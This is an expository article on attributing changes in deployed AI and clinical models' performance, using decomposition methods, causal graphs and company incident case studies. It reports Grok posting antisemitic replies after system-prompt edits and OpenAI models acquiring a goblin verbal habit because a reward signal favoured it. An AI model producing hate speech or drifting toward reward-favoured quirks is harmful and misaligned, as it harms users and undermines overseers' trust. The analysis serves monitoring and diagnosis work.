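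The team simulated a sudden change in patients' risks in 12 scenarios and set each procedure to give a false alarm at most 10% of the time over 4,000 time points. They also tested a naive procedure that used the recorded outcomes without correcting them. It was the fastest when the change affected every patient, partly because doctors' reactions had already made the model look worse, but it was among the slowest in other scenarios. Of the six corrected procedures, those that checked for overly extreme risks detected the change most reliably.

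Randomising follow-up sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, the option doctors chose less often, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one. It made little difference to the check on extreme risks. Feng and colleagues conclude that this check, run on ordinary records, would be a reasonable choice for the readmission model.

That conclusion depends on the records being complete, and the simulation didn't test incomplete ones. The simulated doctors decided solely from the model's predictions, according to the appendix of an earlier version (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*). Real doctors also notice that a patient looks frail or lives alone. An alarm may also mean that the model's predicted risks were too extreme from the start.

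None of the six procedures measures whether patients do better because the hospital uses the model. *From algorithms to action* describes a lung cancer model that would pass an accuracy check and still do harm by steering radiotherapy away from patients with fast-growing tumours. To detect such harm, a hospital would have to randomise the use of the model itself and compare how long patients live.

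### Cost, ethics and permanent holdouts

Short randomised tests are common at the largest companies. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Long tests, and tests that look for harm instead of engagement, are much less common. Long tests compete with other tests for users, and engineers have to maintain two versions. The company also gives up the benefit of the new version for everyone it keeps on the old one, so it usually reserves long holdouts for the most important changes.

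Some comparisons would be wrong to run. A company that suspects an update encourages self-harm can't give it to 2,900 people to confirm it. It has to use replay or written test cases instead, even though these provide weaker evidence about real users. Kirk and colleagues had ethics approval, informed consent and continuous checks on participants' welfare, whereas people in a commercial A/B test may not know they are in one. Similarly, a hospital can't withhold a treatment known to work just to measure a model's accuracy. The randomised version in Feng and colleagues' simulation reduced this problem by making each patient more likely, but not certain, to receive the recommended option.

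A small permanent holdout serves as both monitoring and causal evaluation. If a company with a million users always keeps a random 1% (10,000 people) on an older version, it can plot the difference between the groups every month. Both groups experience the same exams, news and holidays, so a lasting gap measures the effect of the company's changes. The standard error of the gap is about 0.4 points, which gives the company an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 1.1 points.

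The company still could not tell from the chart which of the year's updates opened the gap, so it would need a factorial test or a series of ablations to find out. The old version also gets harder to maintain, and its users must still receive urgent safety fixes, which gradually make it less like the version the company started with. Moving those users to the current version every few months and drawing a new group solves that problem, but the holdout can no longer detect effects that take a year to appear.

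## Separating changes in use from changes in the model

A company that kept no holdout group when satisfaction fell from 86% to 78% has to rely on its records from May and June. It can use them to estimate how much of the fall is associated with a change in what people asked for, and how much with a change in how well the assistant handled the same kinds of request.

### Dividing the eight points

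Suppose the assistant receives two kinds of request, coding and ordinary chat.

| | Share of requests, May | Satisfaction, May | Share of requests, June | Satisfaction, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Chat | 80% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 86% | 100% | 78% |

The mix of requests moved towards coding, where the assistant was already weaker, and satisfaction with coding answers fell by four points. An analyst can divide the loss by making these changes one at a time on paper. Changing the mix first gives:

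0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 90% = 80%

On this reckoning the mix accounts for 6 points, and the fall in coding quality accounts for the other 2. Changing coding quality first gives:

0.2 × 66% + 0.8 × 90% = 85.2%

Now coding quality accounts for only 0.8 points and the mix for 7.2. The two answers differ by 1.2 points, which is the extra 30% of requests that were for coding multiplied by the four-point fall in coding quality. Those 1.2 points were lost only because both changes happened, and the records give no basis for assigning them to either one.

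A common solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It averages each change's contribution over every possible order, which here gives 6.6 points to the mix and 1.4 to coding quality. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) used it to divide up changes in data and listed the conditions that, together, only this rule satisfies. For example, the shares must add up to the total, and a change that never makes a difference must get zero.

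Those conditions define a fair division and don't address causes. The practical questions have exact answers, which differ from 1.4 points. Restoring coding quality now would raise satisfaction by 2 points, because half of all requests are now coding. If the mix had never changed, the fall in coding quality would have lowered satisfaction by 0.8 points.

Two of the people behind the 2021 method have since criticised its averaging in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that when the causal order is known, the Shapley value averages over impossible orders. It builds on a rule common in industry, which changes the mix first and so would give 6 and 2. That order is supported by the fact that a request comes before its answer. But if the fault in coding answers began on 3 June and the new coding users arrived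 on the 20th, anyone who wanted a history of the month would change quality first.

The choice can matter a good deal in practice. When Zhou, Janzing and colleagues applied the industry rule and the 2021 method to one seller's yearly revenue, the contributions of page views and of the share of visitors who bought something swapped places, though the two methods also made different assumptions about which metrics affect which. In the assistant's case, the company can report both orders. The mix accounts for most of the fall either way, and fixing the coding answers would recover at most two points.

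Sampling error may be a bigger problem than the order. If the grader scored 300 conversations in each month, roughly 60 of May's and 150 of June's were about coding. The four-point fall in coding satisfaction then has a standard error of about seven points, so it could easily be chance, though the rise in coding's share of conversations from 20% to 50% is too large to be.

The two shares can also have opposite signs. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service whose success rate falls from 71.4% to 66.7% in a minute. Both of its data centres improved, one from 40 successes in 50 requests to 45 in 50 and the other from 10 in 20 to 55 in 100, but the weaker one was suddenly handling two-thirds of the traffic. If the change in mix is calculated first, the shift in traffic lowered the success rate by 11.4 points and the improvements raised it by 6.7.

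### Inputs, and outcomes given inputs

With any number of request types, the overall score is:

overall score = sum over all x of P(x) × s(x)

Here P(x) is the share of requests of type x, and s(x) is the average score on that type. The overall score can change only if P(x) changes, which is input drift, or if s(x) changes.

Most research on this split concerns predictive models that stay fixed, so a change in s(x) points to concept drift. For the assistant, s(x) can also change because of new weights, an edited system prompt or a stricter grader. The 1.4 points assigned to coding quality therefore may not all come from the model. The company may also be responsible for the 6.6 points assigned to the mix. If a release in June added a coding feature and programmers came to try it, the release caused the change in the mix.

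The split also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the requests. Suppose coding consists of simple tasks, on which satisfaction is always 80%, and hard ones, on which it is always 60%. In May half of the coding requests were hard, so satisfaction on coding averaged 70%. In June 70% were hard, so it averaged 66%. If the analyst sorts the same conversations into three types instead of two, s(x) doesn't change and the mix accounts for the full eight points.

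### A method based on a causal graph

Real systems have many variables that affect one another. Budhathoki and colleagues handle this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, adapted the approach to explain why a predictive model makes more errors in one setting than in another. Their procedure has four steps:

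1. **Draw the graph.** Each variable has a "mechanism", which is the probability of its values given its direct causes. A simple graph for the assistant has one arrow, from type of request to satisfaction, and two mechanisms: the mix of requests, and satisfaction for each type.
2. **List the hybrids.** A hybrid is an imaginary period in which some mechanisms have changed and the others have not. June's mix with May's coding quality is one.
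3. **Estimate the score in each hybrid.** Nobody has data from these periods, so the software reweights the old cases. A case's weight is the product, over the mechanisms that changed, of its new probability divided by its old one. To give May the mix of June, each coding conversation counts 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times and each chat 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times, which gives the 80% found above. When there are many variables, classifiers estimate the ratios, as in WATCH.
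4. **Average over the orders** to get each mechanism's Shapley value.

Ten mechanisms make 1,024 hybrids, so for large graphs the software uses approximations.

The method assumes that the graph is correct and complete, that every variable is recorded, that mechanisms change independently of one another, and that whatever occurs in the new period also occurred in the old one. The graph is the hardest of these to check. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that predicts a variable Y from another variable, X. The model's error changes by the same amount whether X causes Y and the average of X has moved, or Y causes X and the average of Y has moved. The change should be attributed to X in the first case and to Y in the second, but it is generally impossible to tell from records alone which variable causes the other. Budhathoki and colleagues accept that the shares can't be identified from the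 data when the graph can't be.

Because of sampling noise, two samples from an unchanged system almost never match exactly, so every mechanism would appear to contribute to the difference. To prevent this, Budhathoki and colleagues pool the data from both periods and test whether each variable still depends on the period after accounting for its direct causes. If it doesn't, they set its mechanism's share of the difference to zero.

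In their simulations, where they knew the true shares, their estimates were very close when they fitted the correct kind of statistical model. A more flexible model did worse, and its errors grew with the size of the change. Estimating the shares is harder still over short periods. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues found the 2021 method unreliable with only 30 data points, even when they gave it the right graph, and their month-to-month comparisons on real sales data were too noisy to use. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, by Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), describes a more robust method that combines reweighting with regression. It stays accurate when some of its statistical models are wrong, but it still takes the causal graph as given.

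Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the US Midwest, after removing many older patients, and tested it on 250 patients in the South. The model's error (the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome) rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of that increase, or 29.5%, to age. When the researchers added older Midwestern patients to the training data, the gap in error between the regions shrank by 36.6%. So age did matter, as expected, because the researchers had removed the older patients themselves. The exact share is harder to verify because the hospitals also differed in ways the researchers didn't control.

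### When the two periods barely overlap

Reweighting fails if June contains requests that May never had, since no weight can turn zero conversations into some. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get round this by comparing quality only on inputs that are common in both periods. They define a shared mix, in which p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of input x:

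shared frequency of x ∝ p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is large only when x is common in both periods, and zero if x is missing from either. The analysis then runs as follows:

1. A classifier learns to tell from the inputs alone which period a case came from.
2. Each old case gets a weight equal to the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case the probability that it is old. (If one period has more cases, the software corrects for that.) Cases that could have come from either period count most.
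3. The software calculates the old score and the new score on the shared mix.
4. It splits the total change into three parts:

   change = (old score on shared mix − old score on old mix) + (new score on shared mix − old score on shared mix) + (new score on new mix − new score on shared mix)

The middle bracket holds the inputs fixed, so it measures the change in outcomes given inputs. The outer brackets measure the change in inputs. A large final bracket means the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before.

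For the assistant, the shared mix is about 32% coding. Satisfaction on that mix was 83.7% in May and 82.4% in June, so the three parts of the eight-point drop are losses of 2.3, 1.3 and 4.4 points. This split differs from the earlier ones, attributing 6.7 points to the change in mix (the first and third parts) and 1.3 to coding quality.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use US census data to predict whether a person has a job. They trained one model on data from West Virginia, leaving out education, then used it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. Using the method, they attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in how employment depends on the inputs, with a standard error of about one point, and about two points to a change in the inputs themselves. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data,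 its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

In that result, the built-in difference was between the people in the two states, but it appeared as a change in how inputs relate to outcomes because the model's data left out education. The split between simple and hard coding tasks works the same way. A large middle bracket is therefore a reason to look for a missing variable before concluding that the world, or the model, has changed.

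In another test, the researchers trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and then applied it to everyone. Nearly all of the 17-point drop in accuracy fell in the last category, as it should have. Collecting data on older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

The method compares two periods at a time and works only for scores that are averages over cases. If the periods share no inputs, it gives no result.

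For text, an analyst would have to choose how to summarize each request, for example as an embedding, and that choice affects the result. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify satellite images, each of which lost about seven points of accuracy on later images. The method attributed nearly all of the loss to changes in the inputs when it used the ordinary network's summaries of the images. The other network had learned to produce similar summaries for old and new images, and with those summaries the method attributed 5.3 points to changes in outcomes given inputs.

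### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods try to identify something engineers can repair. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, look for groups of cases in which performance fell by more than a chosen tolerance. If they find such a group, they test whether a change in a few variables could explain the decline. Their method doesn't require a detailed causal graph.

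They applied this to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. When the model moved from an academic hospital to one that serves poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new patients. The tests indicated that both the number of past emergency visits and its relation to the outcome had changed. That combination can mean that a variable's definition has changed, so the team checked how each hospital had extracted the data and found that the methods differed. After they corrected this, the test for harm from changed inputs was no longer significant.

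The team used the statistics to decide where to look, then found the cause by reading the extraction procedure. On small samples, the method may leave almost every variable on its list of possible explanations, because it removes a variable only when the data rule it out.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) also deals with faults in data processing. Its example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening might fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will leave. It might also fall because a fault filled in zeros for some subscribers, who are no more likely to leave than before. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases.

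Reweighting handles a real change in use but not a fault in the data. It estimated the model's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cases and false alarms) to within 0.01 when listening really had fallen. When a fault had set half of the records to zero, the estimate was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues instead copy the known fault onto old data for which they have the true outcomes, reweight those data to match current customers, and run the model. They then repeat the run without the fault to estimate how much a repair would help. In week 6 of a 12-week trial with five planted faults, the method showed that one fault was hardly worth repairing, although it affected many customers, and that correcting a payment table would have helped most. The method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The share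 of customers leaving had almost doubled, and Leest and colleagues could not establish why.

The researchers simulated the faults in these experiments and, for the main tests, told the software which ones were present. When they simulated four at once and told it about only some, the estimates got worse with each fault they left out.

### What defeats these methods

When a change goes unrecorded, analysts can attribute its effect to something else. If an engineer edits the system prompt without logging it and this lowers quality on the same requests, the analyst may blame the new weights released that week. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring concentrates on the step that turns inputs into outputs, so changes elsewhere in a system are more likely to go unrecorded.

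New kinds of request have no earlier score for comparison. If the assistant begins to accept video in June and satisfies only half of the people who send it, the overall satisfaction rate falls, but this doesn't show that the assistant has got worse at video. Running those requests through May's version would provide a comparison only if that version could process video.

Users also adapt to the model, which breaks the assumption that use and the model change independently. Suppose a new version is better at coding, and programmers notice and start giving it the hard parts they used to do themselves. Coding satisfaction could then fall because the tasks are harder, even though the model has improved. Comparing tasks of equal difficulty would correct for this, but companies rarely have a good measure of difficulty.

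Hospitals provide some evidence of how much people's reactions to alerts can affect a model's measured performance. Many let staff temporarily mute alerts to reduce alarm fatigue. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of a sepsis model from the software company Epic. When the analysis accounted for muting, the model's ability to distinguish patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off early false alarms, and muting those also silenced the later alerts that mattered. An analyst who looked only at the alerts staff received could mistake a change in muting habits for a change in the model.

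A model's inputs can also reflect people's behaviour. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Epic's model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 63% when using data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to recognize doctors' suspicions. If doctors began to order tests later because they were waiting for an alert, the model's performance would fall even though neither the software nor the disease had changed.

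Rising expectations have a similar effect on ratings. A user who was pleased with a working function last year may now expect a whole program. The same answer to the same request then gets a lower rating, and every method above would show this as a loss of quality. Evaluators can check for this by mixing stored answers from May with new ones and having current users rate them without knowing which are which. If May's answers now score lower than they did in May, users' standards have risen.

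The effects of simultaneous releases may be impossible to separate from the records alone. If a new system prompt and a new search tool reached all users in the same hour, every recorded conversation has either both changes or neither. A causal graph doesn't help, because both releases alter the same mechanism (how the system answers a given request), and that mechanism is assigned a single share of the overall change in behaviour. Dividing that share between the two releases requires testing them separately, by replaying requests or running a randomised test.

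### The Michigan sepsis model

The University of Michigan's hospital was using an earlier version of Epic's sepsis model when the pandemic arrived. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, it switched off the model's alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. It did so without waiting to find out whether the cause was a change in use or a change in the model.

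Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted what the model had been doing at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Share of patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% |
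| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |

The method from the start of this section applies here too. With fewer patients and the old alert rate, there would have been about 622 alerts a day. If the change in patient numbers is counted first, the drop in patients removed about 331 alerts a day and the higher alert rate added 741.

It is unclear why the alert rate rose. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The model may also have become less accurate on patients with a disease that was new to it. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures can't separate these explanations.

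The hospital could reasonably pause the alerts before anyone knew the cause, because both explanations supported doing so. If the alerts were wrong, they wasted nurses' time. Wong and colleagues point out that even if the alerts were right, the usual response was designed for bacterial sepsis and might not suit COVID-19, and accurate alerts can still disrupt a hospital that is short of staff. Some patients with sepsis might have gone unnoticed for longer during the pause, but the hospital could turn the alerts back on at any time. The cause would matter more when the hospital decided whether to resume them, because a less accurate model needs retraining, while an accurate one with sicker patients may only need a higher alert threshold or more nurses.

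## How causes were found in real cases

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have published accounts of how they traced a change in a model's behaviour to its cause. Their engineers rarely had a holdout group or complete records. They worked from complaints, reran tests and undid recent changes, and sometimes identified the faulty operation or training reward.

Investigators can identify the release that started a problem without identifying the mechanism, which is how the release caused it. If a fault disappears when engineers undo a release and returns when they restore it, the release was responsible, even if nobody knows what was wrong with it. Companies often stop the harm at this point, before they know the mechanism. In a notice quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said an update to its serving software had made Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025.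 It said it had rolled the update back, but it did not publish the mechanism until September.

These are the companies' own accounts, mostly of cases they consider solved. Outsiders can check the dates and some of the arithmetic, but they can't see the logs, and companies have an incentive to report causes that look like honest mistakes.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude, 2025

Anthropic opened its investigation in late August 2025, about three weeks after the earliest fault began. From 5 August, this routing fault sent some ordinary, short requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The answers to those requests were worse.

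Misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests in early August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, so an overall average would hide most of the damage. Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted answers were. If misrouting lowered their success rate from 86% to 46%, the overall rate would have fallen by 0.32 percentage points at first and 6.4 points in the worst hour. By the sample-size formula for A/B tests, a company would need to grade about 186,000 conversations from before the fault and as many from after it began to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller fall. About 540 from each period would be enough to detect the larger one.

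If the company graded each type of server separately, about 20 conversations from each would reveal a 40-point gap. But someone would have to think of comparing them, and the logs would have to record which server answered.

The damage also varied across customers. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. For Sonnet 4, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. As a result, people using the same model gave conflicting reports about whether anything was wrong, and each could be accurately describing their own experience.

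Two more faults arrived on 25 and 26 August. One was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever belong in the text, which put Thai characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. The other involved the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for those chips, and it had a longer history:

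1. Anthropic's models calculated the probabilities of the next token as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to run faster. Parts of the calculation could then disagree about which token was the most likely, and the software sometimes discarded that token.
2. In December 2024 engineers noticed the missing tokens at temperature zero and added a workaround.
3. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the mismatch in precision. They released a rewrite that corrected it on 26 August and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.
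4. The workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the software used an approximate search, and for some batch sizes and model configurations this search returned completely wrong results.

Releasing the rewrite caused the problem by exposing a defect in older code. An engineer who searched only the new code might have found no mistake. The faulty search had done no visible harm while the workaround was in place, so the damage came from an interaction, like the one between the search tool and the message trimming in the factorial test.

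This bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether the engineers had switched on debugging tools. The decisive evidence came from a small program that ran the approximate search alone and gave correct results on ordinary processors but wrong ones on TPUs.

Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the damage, and its privacy rules slowed the search for examples. Engineers often couldn't read the bad answers because they had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The company also denied suspicions that it had weakened Claude on purpose to cope with demand.

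Anthropic's diagnosis changed during its investigation. On 9 September, the company announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found and resolved two issues, one affecting Sonnet 4 and the other affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second issue, after noticing user complaints that fitted the compiler bug. Its postmortem of 17 September described three bugs.

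It is still unclear whether the compiler bug affected Sonnet 4. Anthropic believes it may have, but could not reproduce the bug on that model and rolled back the rewrite there as a precaution. Any later improvement in Sonnet 4 could also have come from fixes to the other two faults, which Anthropic made in the first days of September. The company has not explained why the most widespread of the three faults, which sent short requests to servers set up for very long inputs, made the answers worse.

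### Claude Code, 2026

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had three causes, all in the software and settings around the model:

| Change | In force | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April (with a bug) | Faster, cheaper resumption |
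| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter output from Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March and published its findings on 23 April. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives had at first attributed the complaints to deliberate changes made to speed up responses and address users' concerns about token use.

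The cut in reasoning effort worked as designed. Anthropic's tests had shown that it made the model slightly less intelligent but shortened waits considerably, and the company judged the trade-off worthwhile. Many users disagreed, and Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the setting. Most people still kept the default, so the company restored the earlier one.

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made an edit. Claude Code was supposed to delete older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, a bug made it delete all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its own decisions, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users, and its choice of tools seemed odd.

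The bug also explains why some users reported reaching their usage limits sooner. Lower effort can't explain this, because a model that reasons less should use up the limits more slowly. Each deletion changed the text of the conversation, so the servers could no longer reuse stored work from earlier turns and had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this reprocessing used up the limits faster.

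Anthropic's staff did not reproduce the problem at first, partly because many of them used a different version of Claude Code than the public did. An experiment with message queues, running only on internal servers, also made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the app displayed Claude's thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The bug also occurred only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, which ordinary automated tests don't include. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

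The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews. During the inquiry, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 review the original change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

The instruction to write less set Claude a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the inquiry, engineers used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of removing individual lines from the system prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

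This is good evidence about the instruction's effect on that evaluation, though Anthropic hasn't published how many comparisons it made or how large the error bars were. If engineers had tested 20 lines on ten evaluations, about ten of the 200 results would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Scores dropped in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also says the instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so removing it from a different prompt might have made less difference.

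The instruction to write less began on 16 April, so it can't have caused any of the complaints in March. Stella Laurenzo's logs showed trouble from 8 March, when only the lower effort setting was in effect. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three changes should have affected users who had installed the latest version. If these changes caused all the complaints, those users should have complained less that week. Anthropic hasn't published the counts needed to check this.

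Many customers thought instead that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the problems with Claude Code had specific technical causes. Both explanations could be true, because undoing a change shows what effect it had but not why it was made, and a company short of computing power would have good reason to cut reasoning effort and shorten answers. The reasoning bug doesn't fit the rationing theory well, because it made the servers do extra work.

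The outside measurements that Nolan cites are also inconclusive. The security firm Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These nearly equal rates come from three different models, so they are little evidence of whether there was a decline within one month. The head of another security firm, TrustedSec, reported a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The firm tracked defects, security issues and how often Claude completed its tasks. The drop would be important if confirmed, but Nolan doesn't give the number of tasks or the period the firm compared.

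### Grok's offensive posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. xAI says it noticed the behaviour that morning and began investigating immediately. The company traced the problem to an update that had added obsolete instructions to the system at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to its statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

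xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" (quoted in Willison, 2025) to find the responsible instructions. It blamed three lines, which told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

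Ablation is the right kind of test for this question, but xAI published no results. Nobody outside the company knows how often the replies were hateful with and without each line, or whether one line was enough to cause the harm.

The timing also casts doubt on whether the update on the night of 7 July explains Grok's behaviour. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to an earlier change. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had revised Grok's published instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. After the scandal broke, people also shared strange replies from Grok dating back to 5 July, according to the Daily Dot. The 7 July update can't have caused those. But people who search a chatbot's old posts after a scandal will usually find something odd, so a fair comparison would need the rate of such posts before and after each change.

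xAI's explanation also fits some posts better than others. Engadget notes that Grok sometimes brought up the Nazis without any prompting, which is hard to explain by the chatbot copying the tone of a thread.

The Decoder reports that xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying language model, but the model may have contributed too. Another model given the same three lines might have been rude without praising Hitler. Testing this would mean giving the lines to at least two models and comparing each model's output with and without them. Grok's recovery doesn't isolate the cause, because xAI removed the obsolete code and restructured the whole system at the same time.

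### OpenAI's goblins

Over several versions in 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. There was no update that OpenAI could undo to rid ChatGPT of the habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how it arose.

The first clear signal came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming, and no ordinary quality metric would have detected it.

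The habit grew much stronger with GPT-5.4 and prompted another inquiry. OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a setting that adds its own system prompt. That setting produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the average Nerdy response had far more mentions than the average response elsewhere:

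(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78 times as many

OpenAI argued that a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable, but the concentration of goblins in the Nerdy personality's answers is a correlation. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more than most. Either could put goblins in the answers without any fault in training.

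OpenAI then looked at the reward signals used in reinforcement learning. It compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the data sets, the signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with either word.

This is better evidence because it compares answers to the same task. OpenAI doesn't give the number of data sets, but the smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with the creature answers scoring higher in 16. If either kind of answer were equally likely to score higher, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1.3% of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher because OpenAI singled out this signal after looking at others. The creature answers may also have been funnier in general, so the signal could have been rewarding humour. A direct test would be to replace only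 "goblin" with a duller word and score the answer again.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't explain why goblins appeared in ordinary answers. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions through training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from answers with the prompt to answers without it. However, the tracking alone can't rule out that some other reward or batch of data raised both rates.

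Goblin mentions grew much less evenly in everyday use. According to OpenAI's chart in PC Gamer, they rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% in the Nerdy personality, 737% in Quirky, 265% in Friendly and 64% in the default setting, but fell in Efficient and Professional. These figures fit OpenAI's training results if the more sober personalities suppress a habit the model has learned, but they suggest that the prompt still mattered a great deal.

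OpenAI also found a way the habit could pass from one model to the next. Companies often reuse a model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. If some well-rewarded answers mention goblins, the next round of training teaches the model to mention them more often, and its new answers may in turn become examples. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

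GPT-5.5 provides the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI never offered that personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the personality. The reused data is a likely reason, but proving it would require training two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the creature examples and one without, and comparing how often each mentions goblins. Training two more copies, one with the reward and one without, would test the reward's role. OpenAI reports no such comparison.

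OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell, as they were bound to, because that personality had produced two-thirds of them. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered the data. If future models don't mention goblins, nobody will be able to tell from that alone which change worked.

GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin references, so the company suppressed them through Codex's instructions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes the added line, which forbids talk of goblins and similar creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that removes the line, so anyone can run the same tasks with and without it and measure its effect.

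### Comparing checkpoints and internals

OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins through training by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages. Engineers give successive checkpoints the same prompts and note when a behaviour appears. This narrows the search for a cause to the data and rewards used between that checkpoint and the previous one, though these may still include many examples.

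Reviewers who look only at finished answers can miss a small change in a model. *Diff Mining* (2026) introduces a method that compares the probabilities two versions of a model assign to possible next tokens. Differences introduced by fine-tuning can show up even on text unrelated to the new behaviour. For example, a model that mentions goblins unusually often might give the word "goblin" a slightly higher probability in the middle of a recipe, well before the word appears in any recipe it writes.

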